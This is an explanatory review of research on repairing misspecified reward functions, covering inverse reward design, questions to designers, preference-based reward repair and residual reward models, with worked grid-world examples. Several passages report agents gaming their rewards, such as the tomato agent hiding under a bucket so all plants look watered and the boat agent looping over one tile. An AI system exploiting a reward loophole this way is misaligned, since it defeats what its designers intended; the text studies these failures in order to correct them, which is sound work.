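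"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while the test maps included 5 percent lava. The robot using inverse reward design entered lava in fewer runs than one that followed the specified reward literally.

In the simplest version, the robot had a lava detector, but Alice had never had a reason to set its weight. In a harder version, the robot had only 50 raw sensor readings, whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target cells. The robot still avoided lava, because rewards that penalised lava's unusual readings fitted the training map as well as the designer's reward did. All the methods did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as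 a target.

A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as the giant pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention. In the table, a robot that plans for the worst case would go around the cell even if the cell's true weight were +10. The researchers expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to solving this problem.

### Why the method cannot correct the turning agent

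Inverse reward design assumes that the specified reward works in the environment where the designer tested it. The turning agent fails in that environment, so the method makes a wrong inference from the agent's reward.

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to two possible true rewards. One is the specified reward, with returns of 0 for turning and −7 for the trip. The other also subtracts 0.2 points per turn, which makes the returns −10 and −7.2. Suppose also that the designer could have written either a reward that leads to turning or one that leads to the trip, and that β is again 1. The probability that the designer chooses the reward that leads to turning is then 0.999 if turns carry no penalty and 0.057 if they do. Given that the designer chose that reward, the robot assigns a probability of about 95 percent to there being no penalty for turns.

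The problem gets worse if the designer objects more strongly to turning. If her true penalty is 1 point per turn, turning earns −50 and the trip earns −8, so the formula gives a probability of less than one in a billion billion that she would have written this reward. The method therefore rules out the penalties that would fix the behaviour.

Inverse reward design could help if the designer had tested the agent only where its reward worked. For example, in the variant where the goal step earns a full point, an agent tested with the goal one step straight ahead walks to it. A penalty on turns fits this behaviour at least as well as no penalty. In the full grid, a cautious planner that considered a penalty of 1 point possible would compare −7 for the trip with −50 for turning, and choose the trip. So inverse reward design suits failures that appear only after testing, while marking bad trajectories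 suits those that a person can already see.

### Choosing between reward functions

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) ask the designer follow-up questions. In their example, Alice is building an assistant that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid a night flight. Her first reward function considers only the price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. After she adds a penalty for stops, it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. From the next set of flights, the assistant buys a cheap night flight because she forgot to penalise those.

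Inverse reward design cannot settle this, because its only evidence is that the $7 flight was the best in training. Mindermann and colleagues therefore ask Alice to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One leads to the $6 night flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither but prefers the second, which shows that avoiding a night flight is worth more than $2 to her.

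Ranking five reward functions, including the bad ones, gives much more information than naming the best, because a full ranking has 5! = 120 possible outcomes instead of 5. The method chooses a next question whose answer it cannot predict but which Alice could answer confidently. It can also have her set a single weight while the others stay fixed, for example with a slider that shows how the behaviour changes.

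The tests used simulated answers in two settings, a flight task with 100 flights and a ten-by-ten grid with 20 hot or cold objects. Asking about small sets of randomly chosen reward functions led to better behaviour in new environments than full inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Choosing more informative sets improved the results further.

The method still cannot learn about lava from a map without lava. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that if a feature is absent from the training environment, no choice between reward functions reveals its weight. Alice's training flights did include night flights, so the answer to a question could depend on them.

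*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) therefore moves the questions to environments the agent meets after deployment. The agent collects these in batches, asks which reward function works best in each, and plans cautiously until it has learned enough. In a 12-by-12 grid, it found the true reward after 10 to 30 simulated answers. When the questions covered only a single environment, the agent needed about 50 answers to get close to the true reward and never identified it completely. The batch method needed about 40 answers when each new batch introduced features the agent had not seen.

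With a strong penalty for uncertainty, the cautious planner kept the agent near its starting cell, a failure that Liampas calls "blindness to success". An even stronger penalty could make the agent choose a harmful action with a known reward over a useful action whose reward is unknown.

### Asking what the person expected

A reward function can also fail because the designer misunderstands the environment. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The designer has mixed them up. If she rewards the agent for pressing the switch she thinks is safe, it ends up in the unsafe state, and a reward function that led it to the safe state would look wrong to her.

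They conclude that a method such as inverse reward design may have no single true reward to find. But their example works only because the agent cannot act or receive any reward after pressing a switch. If the designer could reward arrival in the safe state, the same reward function would be correct both under her beliefs and in reality. The example shows that a designer's mistaken beliefs can matter, but not that searching for a true reward is generally hopeless.

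One approach replaces the true reward with expectations about how often the agent should visit certain states, for example that it never enters a puddle or that it reaches the goal at least sometimes. Under this approach, a reward is misspecified if some policy that is optimal for it breaks one of these expectations in the real environment.

Their method starts with the specified reward and a model of the environment as the person imagines it:

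1. It finds the states that no optimal policy visits in the imagined environment. The person may want the agent to avoid these.
2. It finds the states that every optimal policy visits there. The person may want the agent to reach these.
3. It looks for a policy that meets all these possible expectations in the real environment.
4. If there is none, it asks about the states that cause the conflict, with questions such as "do I need to avoid s?", and tries again.

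This can correct the turning agent if the designer made the right kind of mistake. Suppose she imagined an agent that can step in any direction without turning. Every action would then cost a point, so the trip would return −7 and wandering for 50 steps would return −50. Every optimal policy in this imagined grid reaches the goal, and every other cell lies on at least one shortest route, so the method has nothing to avoid. It would find a policy that reaches the goal in the real grid without asking any questions. The agent might still turn ten circles first, because the method only tries to meet the expectations, not to save time.

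The published formula needs a small correction for this to work. It requires the agent to visit each goal state with a frequency of at least zero, and an agent that never visits those states also meets that requirement. The code presumably requires a frequency above zero.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested five kinds of small grid with simulated answers. The table gives averages for the largest grid of each kind.

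| Task | What the person has wrong | Questions | Expectations broken by the comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway, 11×11 | Does not know about a moving walkway | 14.25 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles, 11×11 | Details of the obstacles | 11.75 | 6 |
| Four rooms, 12×12 | Which doors the robot can use | 4.44 | 1 |
| Puddle, 11×11 | Where the different terrain is | 2.44 | 1.3 |
| Maze, 9×9 | Which paths are open | 7.5 | 1.42 |

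Even 14 questions cover only about an eighth of the 121 cells, and the calculations took less than four minutes. The comparison with the other method is less informative. Mechergui and Sreedharan call that method a modified form of inverse reward design, but they left out the inference step. Their version rewarded every possible goal state, penalised every possible forbidden state, and asked no questions. The table therefore shows the value of asking questions rather than a weakness of inverse reward design itself.

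The researchers' method guarantees that its policy breaks no expectations, but it needs correct answers and an accurate model of what the person believes. They assume they have that model, which would be difficult to get from a real user.

### Features that demonstrations neglect

People can also leave a feature out when they show a robot what to do. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person guiding a robot arm as it carries a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether the distance did not matter or the person was too busy to control it.

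Their model of demonstrations shows why:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ)

φᵢ is the amount of feature i in the trajectory, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the demonstrations. If someone paid no attention to the laptop, βᵢ is zero, and every value of θᵢ fits equally well.

Merker and colleagues treat wide variation in a feature across demonstrations as a sign that the person may have neglected it, since a carefully controlled feature should stay similar. To decide what counts as wide, they simulate demonstrators who control different combinations of features and record how much each feature usually varies with and without control. The robot then finds the combination of controlled features that best explains the real demonstrations, names the neglected features, and asks for new demonstrations that take them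 into account. When it learns the reward, it relies on the new demonstrations for the neglected features and on the first ones for the rest.

One test used a five-by-five grid in which the agent had to reach a goal while keeping away from an obstacle. The two features were the distances to the goal and the obstacle, and the initial demonstrations neglected one of them. The researchers generated 30,000 trajectories of nine states each and kept a fifth of them for testing. In their standard procedure, a simulated person gives ten initial demonstrations and up to five more on request. They compared several ways of choosing what to ask about:

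- The full method asks about the feature it identifies as neglected.
- A version without weighting asks the same question but treats all demonstrations alike.
- One random baseline picks a new feature for each demonstration, and another picks once and keeps asking about the same feature.
- An oracle knows which feature the demonstrations neglected.

The score was the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest. The full method matched the oracle, while the baselines levelled off at lower scores. A random choice between the two features is right half the time, so asking about the correct one clearly helps. But the grid is an easy test of detection because the method has very few possibilities to distinguish. In a simulated robot-arm task with four relevant and four irrelevant features, a language model first removed the irrelevant ones, and the method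 again generally did better than random questions.

The evidence from real people is weaker. Twelve participants guided a robot arm under three conditions. The normalised reward rose by 0.021 when the robot named the neglected feature, but fell by 0.018 when it gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed its current behaviour. Most of this difference seems to come from the weighting. Without weighting, the reward fell by 0.017 even when the robot named the feature. With weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The robot was given the correct feature, so the study did not test whether it could detect what real people neglect.

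### Comparisons aimed at the gaps

Asking for more demonstrations makes more work for someone who has already struggled to show everything at once. In a second study, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead shows the person two trajectories and asks which is better.

The demonstrations give the robot initial estimates of all the weights, but those for neglected features can be misleading. If the person happened to pass close to the laptop several times, the robot may have learned that closeness is good and would need several comparisons to unlearn this. Merker and colleagues therefore change the prior before the first question. The robot keeps its estimates for features the person demonstrated well, discards them for neglected features, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Its remaining uncertainty is mostly about the neglected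 features, so a standard rule for choosing informative questions selects trajectories that differ in those features.

They tested the changed prior in two simulated tasks, carrying coffee past a laptop and carrying a sharp utensil near a stove and a person. Each task had four relevant features and four distractors. The demonstrations neglected one or two of the relevant features, for 20 combinations in all. On average, the changed prior scored 13.0 percent higher than the standard method after five comparisons and 11.3 percent higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 percent, after four comparisons, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

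The robot can also name the neglected feature and ask people to concentrate on it. In the simulations with one neglected feature, this helped at first, but the score later fell. The answers gave no information about how to balance that feature against the others, and because the method limits the overall size of the weights, the other features' weights shrank as that feature's weight grew.

Twelve people then answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks under four conditions. Both the changed prior and the explanation significantly improved the learned reward, and the combination worked best. Naming the feature also lowered the average workload rating from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale. These results are more convincing than those of the first study, but the robot was again told which feature the demonstrations neglected, and the demonstrations were simulated.

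If the robot wrongly classifies a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discards a good estimate and performs worse until the comparisons provide a new one.

### When the feature is not on the list

Both studies by Merker and colleagues start with a list of candidate features. A robot that measures only the cup's tilt and its height above the table will never ask about the laptop, however much the cup's distance from it varies. If the list is wrong, asking more questions can even make the robot confident in a wrong answer. Mindermann and colleagues gave their method only linear reward functions to choose from, although the true reward also depended on combinations of features. The method's uncertainty fell, but it still behaved badly in new environments.

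A person can instead teach the robot a new feature. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) builds on a method in which the person moves the robot's arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from above the laptop to beside it. A neural network then learns a quantity that falls along each of these paths. But if a cup stands next to the laptop, the movement leads away from both, and the robot cannot tell which one mattered.

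Ngui and colleagues keep the robot's movement fixed and let the person move the objects. If the person slides the laptop out of the way and leaves the cup where it is, only the laptop can explain the change. In their test, none of the models learned from movements of the arm that the laptop was the problem. When the laptop moved instead, a model given each object's position relative to the robot's hand learned a feature close to the true one. Two models that had to work out these positions themselves marked too large an area as bad, and the older method did not connect the feature with the laptop.

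The researchers made all these examples themselves and leave a user study to future work. They also had to give the models each object's type and properties, such as whether a cup was open, so the robot could learn a new feature only from information it already had. The person also has to know what to teach. Alice could move a patch of lava around a simulated map only after she had thought of lava. Until then, her robot's best protection is to notice unfamiliar sensor readings, which fails if lava looks like dirt to its sensors.

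## Watering tomatoes and repairing a reward from comparisons

Sensors can also mislead an agent about how well it is doing. In the tomato-watering grid of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, an agent waters plants by walking onto their cells, and each plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at each time step. The specified reward is the number of plants that look watered, while the hidden performance function, which serves as the true reward, counts the plants that are watered. The two differ only when the agent stands on one particular cell, where it puts a bucket over its head and sees every plant as watered.

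Suppose there are ten plants and the agent walks a circuit that passes each of them every 20 steps. A plant is still watered k steps after a visit with probability 0.97ᵏ. Over the whole circuit this averages

(1 − 0.97²⁰) / (20 × 0.03) ≈ 0.76

so the agent earns about 7.6 points per step. Under the bucket it earns 10. Meanwhile the plants dry out, and if all ten start out watered, only about 5 percent are likely to be watered after 100 steps, the longest an episode can last.

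Two well-known learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants. The test may seem unfair because, according to *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the agent cannot know that the bucket is not an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters everything at once.

The reward in the turning grid lacked a penalty, whereas the reward in the tomato example is too high in one state. The designer thought of the right quantity but measured it badly. No penalty was forgotten, because standing in the bucket cell does no damage, but the agent receives reward there for work it has not done. In this example, a correction has to lower the reward in that cell by more than 2.4 points per step and can leave the rest unchanged.

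The same set of environments includes a grid version of the boat race, which gives the agent 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. Both algorithms learned to step back and forth over one tile, which gives as much reward as sailing round the track. So an agent can learn to exploit a loophole even when it gives only as much reward as the intended behaviour, while the bucket gives strictly more.

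Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a variant with nine tomatoes. The true reward function rewards the agent for its first visit to each tomato. The specified one also rewards it for being at a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes look watered, so the best policy under the specified reward is to walk to the sprinkler and stay there. A person who watched that run and one that watered three tomatoes would easily say which was better. The group's method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, learns a correction term from such answers. The person does not have to explain what went wrong, as they do in the method that marks bad trajectories.

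### Predicting which run a person prefers

To learn from comparisons, an algorithm needs a rule that connects rewards to answers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two runs have returns R₁ and R₂, the probability that a person prefers run 1 is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

The probability depends only on the difference between the returns. Equal returns give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 point gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 points gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward function to make the person's answers likely, by minimising −log P for each answer.

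In the turning grid with 50-step episodes, the specified reward gives −7 for the trip to the goal and 0 for turning on the spot. The model assigns a probability of 1/(1 + e⁷), or about 0.001, to a person preferring the trip. If the person does prefer it, the loss is 7.0. A correction of −0.2 per turn changes the returns to −7.2 and −10, which raises the probability to about 0.94 and lowers the loss to 0.06.

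Other corrections would fit the answer equally well. For example, a bonus of 1.225 points for each forward step also puts the trip 2.8 points ahead, with returns of 2.8 and 0. But each forward step would then earn a net 0.225 points, so an agent could collect 11.25 points by pushing against a wall for 50 steps.

### One round of repair

The person supplies the specified reward and a reference policy, which is any existing policy, such as one copied from a few demonstrations. It does not have to be good. Each round then has four steps:

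1. Train a policy on the current reward. In the first round, this is the specified reward.
2. Run the trained policy and the reference policy several times each.
3. Pair every run of one policy with every run of the other, and ask the person which is better.
4. Train a neural network, g, on all the comparisons so far. It gives a correction for each move, and the new reward is the specified reward plus g.

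The loss for training g has two terms besides the usual one:

loss = preference loss + λ₁ × average of [g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] over pairs the specified reward ranks correctly + λ₂ × average of g(better run)² over the other pairs

Here g(τ) is the total correction along a run τ. The λ₁ term keeps the correction small where the specified reward already agrees with the person. Where they disagree, the λ₂ term keeps the better run's return close to its original value, so the easiest way to fit the person's answer is to lower the worse run's return.

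In the turning grid, a correction of −0.2 per turn changes the trip's return by 0.2, which squares to 0.04. The bonus for forward steps changes the return by 9.8, which squares to about 96. The extra term therefore strongly favours the penalty on turns, which happens to be the repair that works.

This preference for lowering rewards comes from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' assumption that designers write rewards at least as high as the true reward for every move. Forgetting a penalty fits this assumption, as does setting the sprinkler's reward too high. But a good repair can also raise a reward. A bonus of 9.8 points for reaching the goal would fix the turning agent, yet the λ₂ term would count it as heavily as the harmful bonus for forward steps, because the term depends only on the total for the run.

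Both weights are 10 divided by the number of pairs that the specified reward ranks correctly, so the extra terms shrink as these pairs accumulate. The comparisons then count for more, and the method can also raise rewards if the answers require it.

### Four tasks and thousands of comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the tomato grid and three larger simulations.

| Task | Fault in the specified reward | Behaviour it produces | Steps per run | Comparisons per round |
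|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | Pays for being at the sprinkler | Agent stays at the sprinkler | 100 | 361 |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of average commute time | Self-driving cars block the on-ramp so that highway traffic keeps moving | 300 | 361 |
| Blood glucose | Cost of treatment in place of health risk | Agent saves money at the patient's expense | 5,760 | 1,521 |
| Pandemic | No term for the political cost of lockdowns | Strict rules stay in force when infections are low | 192 | 6,241 |

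A program answered the comparisons at random, with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model gives for the true reward. The main alternatives were:

- Learning from scratch, which ignores the specified reward and learns a whole reward from comparisons. It trains five networks and asks about the pairs on which their predictions vary most. Its pool of runs included some from the reference policy.
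- Staying close to the reference, which trains on the specified reward, penalises the agent for departing from the reference policy, and asks nothing.
- Residual reward modelling, which also learns a correction, but with the ordinary loss and from runs of the current policy alone.

Two further methods added the penalty for leaving the reference policy to learning from scratch and to residual reward modelling.

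Returns are scaled so that the reference policy scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 1. After two rounds, reward repair scored higher than every alternative in three of the four tasks and matched learning from scratch in traffic. Two rounds used 722 comparisons for tomatoes and traffic, 3,042 for glucose and 12,482 for the pandemic. By the end, repair matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks, and its policies were much better than the reference policies.

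These averages come from three runs with different random seeds. For the 2026 revision, the researchers added six more seeds for repair and the four alternatives that use comparisons, though with fewer rounds outside the tomato grid. They then averaged the middle five of the nine results. Repair was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round of each task except traffic. A lead in one round is weak evidence, but from the second round on, repair's average was at least as high as every alternative's in all tasks. So the advantage looks real for tomatoes, glucose and the pandemic, and uncertain for traffic.

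A person would find this many comparisons daunting, although the work is somewhat less than it appears. The 361 pairs in a tomato round come from only 38 runs, so ranking those runs from best to worst would answer every question. The 6,241 pandemic pairs come from 158 runs, each with 192 decisions about lockdowns. The repair also worked less well in the tomato grid when the researchers made the simulated answers noisier, so that a pair previously judged correctly 90 percent of the time was judged correctly only 75 percent of the time.

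All the learning methods also had help that a designer would not have. The researchers chose settings such as network size and learning rate using comparisons that included runs of a policy trained on the true reward. This should not favour repair over the other methods that learn from comparisons, but all of them might need more comparisons in practice.

### Where the advantage comes from

When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the repair method's loss with the ordinary one, the method did worse and was less stable in every task. In the tomato grid, for example, the reference policy visits only three tomatoes, but its runs are still preferred to runs that end at the sprinkler. The ordinary loss fits these preferences by raising the reward for the reference policy's moves. An agent trained on that reward copies the moves and ignores the tomatoes on the right-hand side of the grid. Lowering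 the sprinkler's reward instead leaves all nine tomatoes at their original value, so the agent has a reason to visit them.

Leaving out only one of the two extra terms made no difference in the tomato and traffic tasks. The term for correctly ranked pairs mattered more in the pandemic task, and the term that protects the better run mattered more in the glucose task. Even with the new loss, residual reward modelling needed more comparisons than repair in every task except traffic.

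The method also compares the current policy with a reference policy, which can be very bad. Results were largely unchanged when the reference policy was an untrained network with random weights. The researchers conclude that the reference policy mainly has to reach different states from the current policy. Comparing some of the current policy's runs with each other eventually gave better results in the pandemic task, but it slowed early progress there and in the tomato grid. In the glucose task, it led to a decline in later rounds.

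The researchers also tested specified rewards that were meant to be too low. When the tomato reward penalised visits to three of the nine tomatoes, repair needed more comparisons but still came close to the best possible return. Repairing a traffic reward that lacked its speed term took one round. Their pandemic test is less relevant because the penalty for critical cases in its reward was 20 times too small, which makes the reward too high and therefore generous by their own definition.

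Repair failed in the tomato grid when the specified reward was a random neural network. The extra terms preserve whatever the specified reward contains, which makes sense only if that reward contains something useful.

### Why learning from scratch was unstable

A reward that a network learns from scratch can reproduce the fault that repair is meant to fix. In the tomato grid, runs that visit more tomatoes win the comparisons. After 1,800 answers, or about five rounds, the network had learned to reward the agent whenever it entered a tomato cell, whereas the true reward is given only for the first visit.

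If the network gives 1 point per entry, visiting all nine tomatoes once earns 9 points, but an agent that reaches a tomato after ten steps and keeps re-entering its cell earns about 90. The trained agent did stay at a single tomato. This is the same failure as the boat in the lagoon, except that the reward came from comparisons rather than from a designer.

New comparisons can correct this, but performance then rose and fell from round to round, because a small change in the reward can make a completely different policy the best one. A designer who could not measure the true return would not know which round to stop at. The specified reward already counted only first visits, so the learned correction only had to account for the sprinkler.

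That advantage depends on how much of the specified reward is right. If it were wrong almost everywhere, the correction would be as complicated as a whole reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore recommend learning a reward from scratch when no informative specified reward is available.

### The simpler version for robots

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues independently had the same basic idea and applied it to robots in *Residual Reward Models* (2025). They add a learned correction, the residual, to a reward that exists before training, the prior. The prior can be a rule of thumb (such as the distance from the robot's hand to an object), code from a language model, or a reward learned from demonstrations. They train the residual on short clips with the ordinary preference loss and limit it to between −1 and 1 per step, after rescaling the prior to a similar size.

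Tests of the residual method used ten seeds per task, mostly in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The method learned faster than PEBBLE, a standard method that learns from scratch. In one test, agents trained on the priors alone succeeded at most 60 percent of the time, and adding the residual raised this to 100 percent. With only 5 comparisons per batch instead of 50, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60 percent, while the residual method stayed at 85 percent or more with a hand-written or language-model prior.

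The prior also helped when some answers were wrong. When 10 percent of the answers in a button-pressing task were mistaken, the method succeeded 98.8 percent of the time with a hand-written prior, compared with 16.0 percent for a baseline that learned from scratch. When 15 percent were mistaken, the rates fell to 46.0 and 2.3 percent.

The method even worked with a prior multiplied by −1. The residual network receives the prior's value as an input, so it can learn to reverse it. The method also worked with random priors, unlike reward repair with a random network. One likely reason is that the method's loss does not encourage preserving the prior when the prior already ranks a pair correctly.

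Most of these tests used simulated answers, but five volunteers also gave 400 comparisons for a window-opening task. The residual method again learned faster than PEBBLE. The volunteers saw each clip's cumulative reward as a rough guide, so their answers were not based on the behaviour alone. In a test on a real robot arm, policies trained with the residual method for 600,000 steps in simulation picked up a block and carried it to a target 85 percent of the time, while policies trained with PEBBLE for as long never did.

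Yet residual reward modelling did badly in the tomato grid. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the method's first agent walked straight to the sprinkler and passed three tomatoes on the way. Its runs that watered more of these three won the comparisons, so the correction raised the reward for visiting them. The next agent had even less reason to leave that part of the grid, and the method never obtained a run that included the tomatoes in the top half.

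The turning agent would be an extreme case. Once it only turns, two recordings of it look the same, so the network can't learn anything from comparing them. Cao and colleagues mostly used priors that already drew the robot towards its task, so its own runs differed in useful ways. A residual alone therefore seems suited to a reward that is roughly right, and a reference policy matters more when the reward leads the agent to useless behaviour.

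*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) combines a residual with a reward that a language model writes as code. A vision-language model compares the video clips in place of a person. It can rank a clip lower because the robot hits a nail with the handle of the hammer, even if the nail goes in. *CoRe* limits both parts of the reward to between −0.5 and 0.5, so the residual can cancel the largest reward from the code but cannot turn it into a penalty.

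### Whole runs or short clips

Cao and colleagues compare short clips, while Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare whole runs in every task except glucose. The turning grid shows why this difference matters. Suppose the true reward subtracts 0.2 points for each turn. A clip of four turns then totals −0.8, and a clip of four steps towards the goal totals −4. Even with the true reward, the Bradley–Terry model gives a 96 percent probability that a person will prefer the turning clip, but most people would surely prefer the clip in which the agent gets closer to the goal. Over whole runs, turning totals −10 and heading for the goal totals −7.2, so the model sensibly predicts a preference for heading for the goal.

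Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, discuss this doubt about judging clips by the reward within them and investigate regret as an alternative. Regret measures how much a clip loses compared with the best possible behaviour. The four steps towards the goal lose nothing and the four turns lose 0.8 points, so a model based on regret predicts that people will prefer walking. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, point out that a model that describes people's answers poorly risks producing a learned reward that poorly approximates what they want.

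Whole runs also have a drawback, because one answer covers hundreds of moves and the network has to learn which of them made the run worse. The researchers suspect that this caused some of the noise in their repair results. Glucose runs were too long to fit in the computer's memory, so they split each one into three parts of 1,920 steps.

### What the theorems guarantee

The strongest theorems about reward repair cover a version with an extra form of exploration. Before asking for comparisons, this version uses the answers so far to work out which policies could still be the best. If the current policy and the reference policy are both candidates, and comparing them would be informative enough, it compares those two. Otherwise it compares the two candidates whose difference is most uncertain.

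For this version, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a bound on cumulative regret, the total return lost by running the chosen policies instead of the best one. Over T rounds, this regret grows at most roughly in proportion to √T. With 100 times as many rounds, the bound on the average loss per round falls to about a tenth. The proof assumes that people answer according to the Bradley–Terry model and that a run's return is a weighted sum of known features.

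These bounds do not cover the version tested on the four tasks. Finding the most uncertain pair of policies is intractable when the reward is a neural network, so the researchers set C₁, the constant that controls the extra exploration, to zero, although the proof requires it to be at least 1. They checked the full version on tiny random problems with six states and 729 policies. Over 50,000 rounds, regret grew more slowly than √T in the second half, as predicted. But they had to make the method much more confident than the theorem allows, because otherwise it would never have ruled out a policy.

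The tested version has a weaker guarantee. Once the best policy for the repaired reward stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The argument is short:

1. The data already include comparisons between this policy and the reference policy.
2. The repaired reward agrees with all those comparisons.
3. The policy is the best one for the repaired reward, so that reward cannot rank it below the reference policy.
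4. The person's answers therefore do not rank it below the reference policy either.

The theorem requires unlimited comparisons and error-free answers based on regret, whereas the experiments used noisy answers based on summed rewards. It also guarantees little if the reference policy is bad. For example, if the reference policy turned on the spot, an agent that did the same would meet the guarantee. The results with random reference policies were far better than the theorem guarantees.

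### When the repair stops too early

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use two small examples to show where the tested version succeeds and where it fails. The agent makes a single choice among four options, and the reference policy always chooses C. The numbers below are made up to fit their description.

| Option | Specified reward | True reward, first example | True reward, second example |
|---|---|---|---|
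| A | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| C (reference) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The agent begins with A. The person prefers C to A, and the repair lowers A's reward below 4 without changing the other rewards. The agent now chooses D, which is the best option in the first example, so one comparison was enough. With n options, a method that compared random pairs would need n/2 comparisons on average to reach a pair that included A, or 50 with 100 options.

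In the second example, B is the best option, but nobody compares it with anything. The person prefers D to C, and the specified reward already ranks them that way. The extra terms therefore discourage any further change, and the agent stays with D, 3 points below B.

The researchers attribute this to the extra terms, but the ordinary loss would not help because it would only widen D's lead over C. The repair stops because D beats a weak reference policy, so further comparisons with that policy provide no information about B. The extra exploration in the full version is meant for such cases. A better reference policy that chose B would also solve the problem.

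### Training for longer

A repaired reward should also work for agents that played no part in the repair. McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found that some learned rewards do not. A new agent trained on the finished reward may do poorly even when the agent trained alongside the reward did well.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore trained new policies on their repaired rewards, with new random seeds and for more steps than during the repair. The new policies came close to the best possible return in the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks. Longer training maintained performance in the traffic task and improved it in the pandemic task, but eventually made it worse in the glucose task. The comparisons had covered only the behaviour of policies with a certain amount of training, and further training probably led to behaviour that the comparisons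 did not include.

The researchers advise training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. This avoids the decline they observed, but a designer then cannot safely use extra computing power to improve the policy. A designer who wants to train for longer could first compare runs of the longer-trained policy with runs of the reference policy and repair the reward again.

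## Rewriting the reward by hand or with a language model

Most designers correct a reward function by hand rather than with an algorithm that learns from feedback. They train an agent, watch it, edit the function and train again. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92 percent said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The designer has to notice the fault and work out which change to the function would fix it.

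### An agent that drinks and never eats

Booth and colleagues tested how well people write reward functions by hand in Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps, and at each one it can move to a neighbouring cell, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food. At each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and it then has to drink at the water before it can eat again. The true measure of success is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

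A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows the true measure in this form and two participants' reward functions.

| State | True measure | Participant 25 | Participant 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

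Thirty practitioners, most of them PhD students, had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings. Any of the available algorithms could have learned from the true measure, but 97 percent of them wrote a more elaborate reward. Sixteen participants (53 percent) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that its best policy scored worse on the true measure for some positions of the food and water.

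Participant 25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The best policy under the participant's reward values is to stay at the water and drink for ever, even though the ranking seems sensible, since the agent must drink before it can eat.

Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the 4×4 version of the grid. On a lucky trip, the agent gets thirsty only after it has started eating:

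- Nine steps to the food, hungry but not thirsty, earn 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points.
- About ten meals before thirst returns earn at most 10 points.
- Nine steps back, hungry and thirsty, lose 9 points.

That makes 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. The agent also has only a 39 percent chance (0.9⁹) of reaching the food before it gets thirsty. An agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 per step. Even if it gets thirsty on one step in ten, it averages 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.17. The agent at the water therefore collects between 34 and 60 points in an episode but scores 0 by the true measure.

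The participant had judged each state on its own, as 83 percent of the group did. Only 30 percent mentioned rewards adding up over time. One of them, Participant 23, warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect points at the water. Yet the reward function that Booth and colleagues report for this participant gives 0.5 for that state. This reward function works when the food and water are in adjacent corners, but not when they are in opposite ones.

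Testing could easily miss this. Each new training run placed the food and water at random, and 4 of the 12 possible placements put them in opposite corners. About one in five people who trained four agents would never see such a placement. In the study, 25 participants wrote rewards that worked for adjacent corners, but only 14 wrote rewards that worked for opposite ones.

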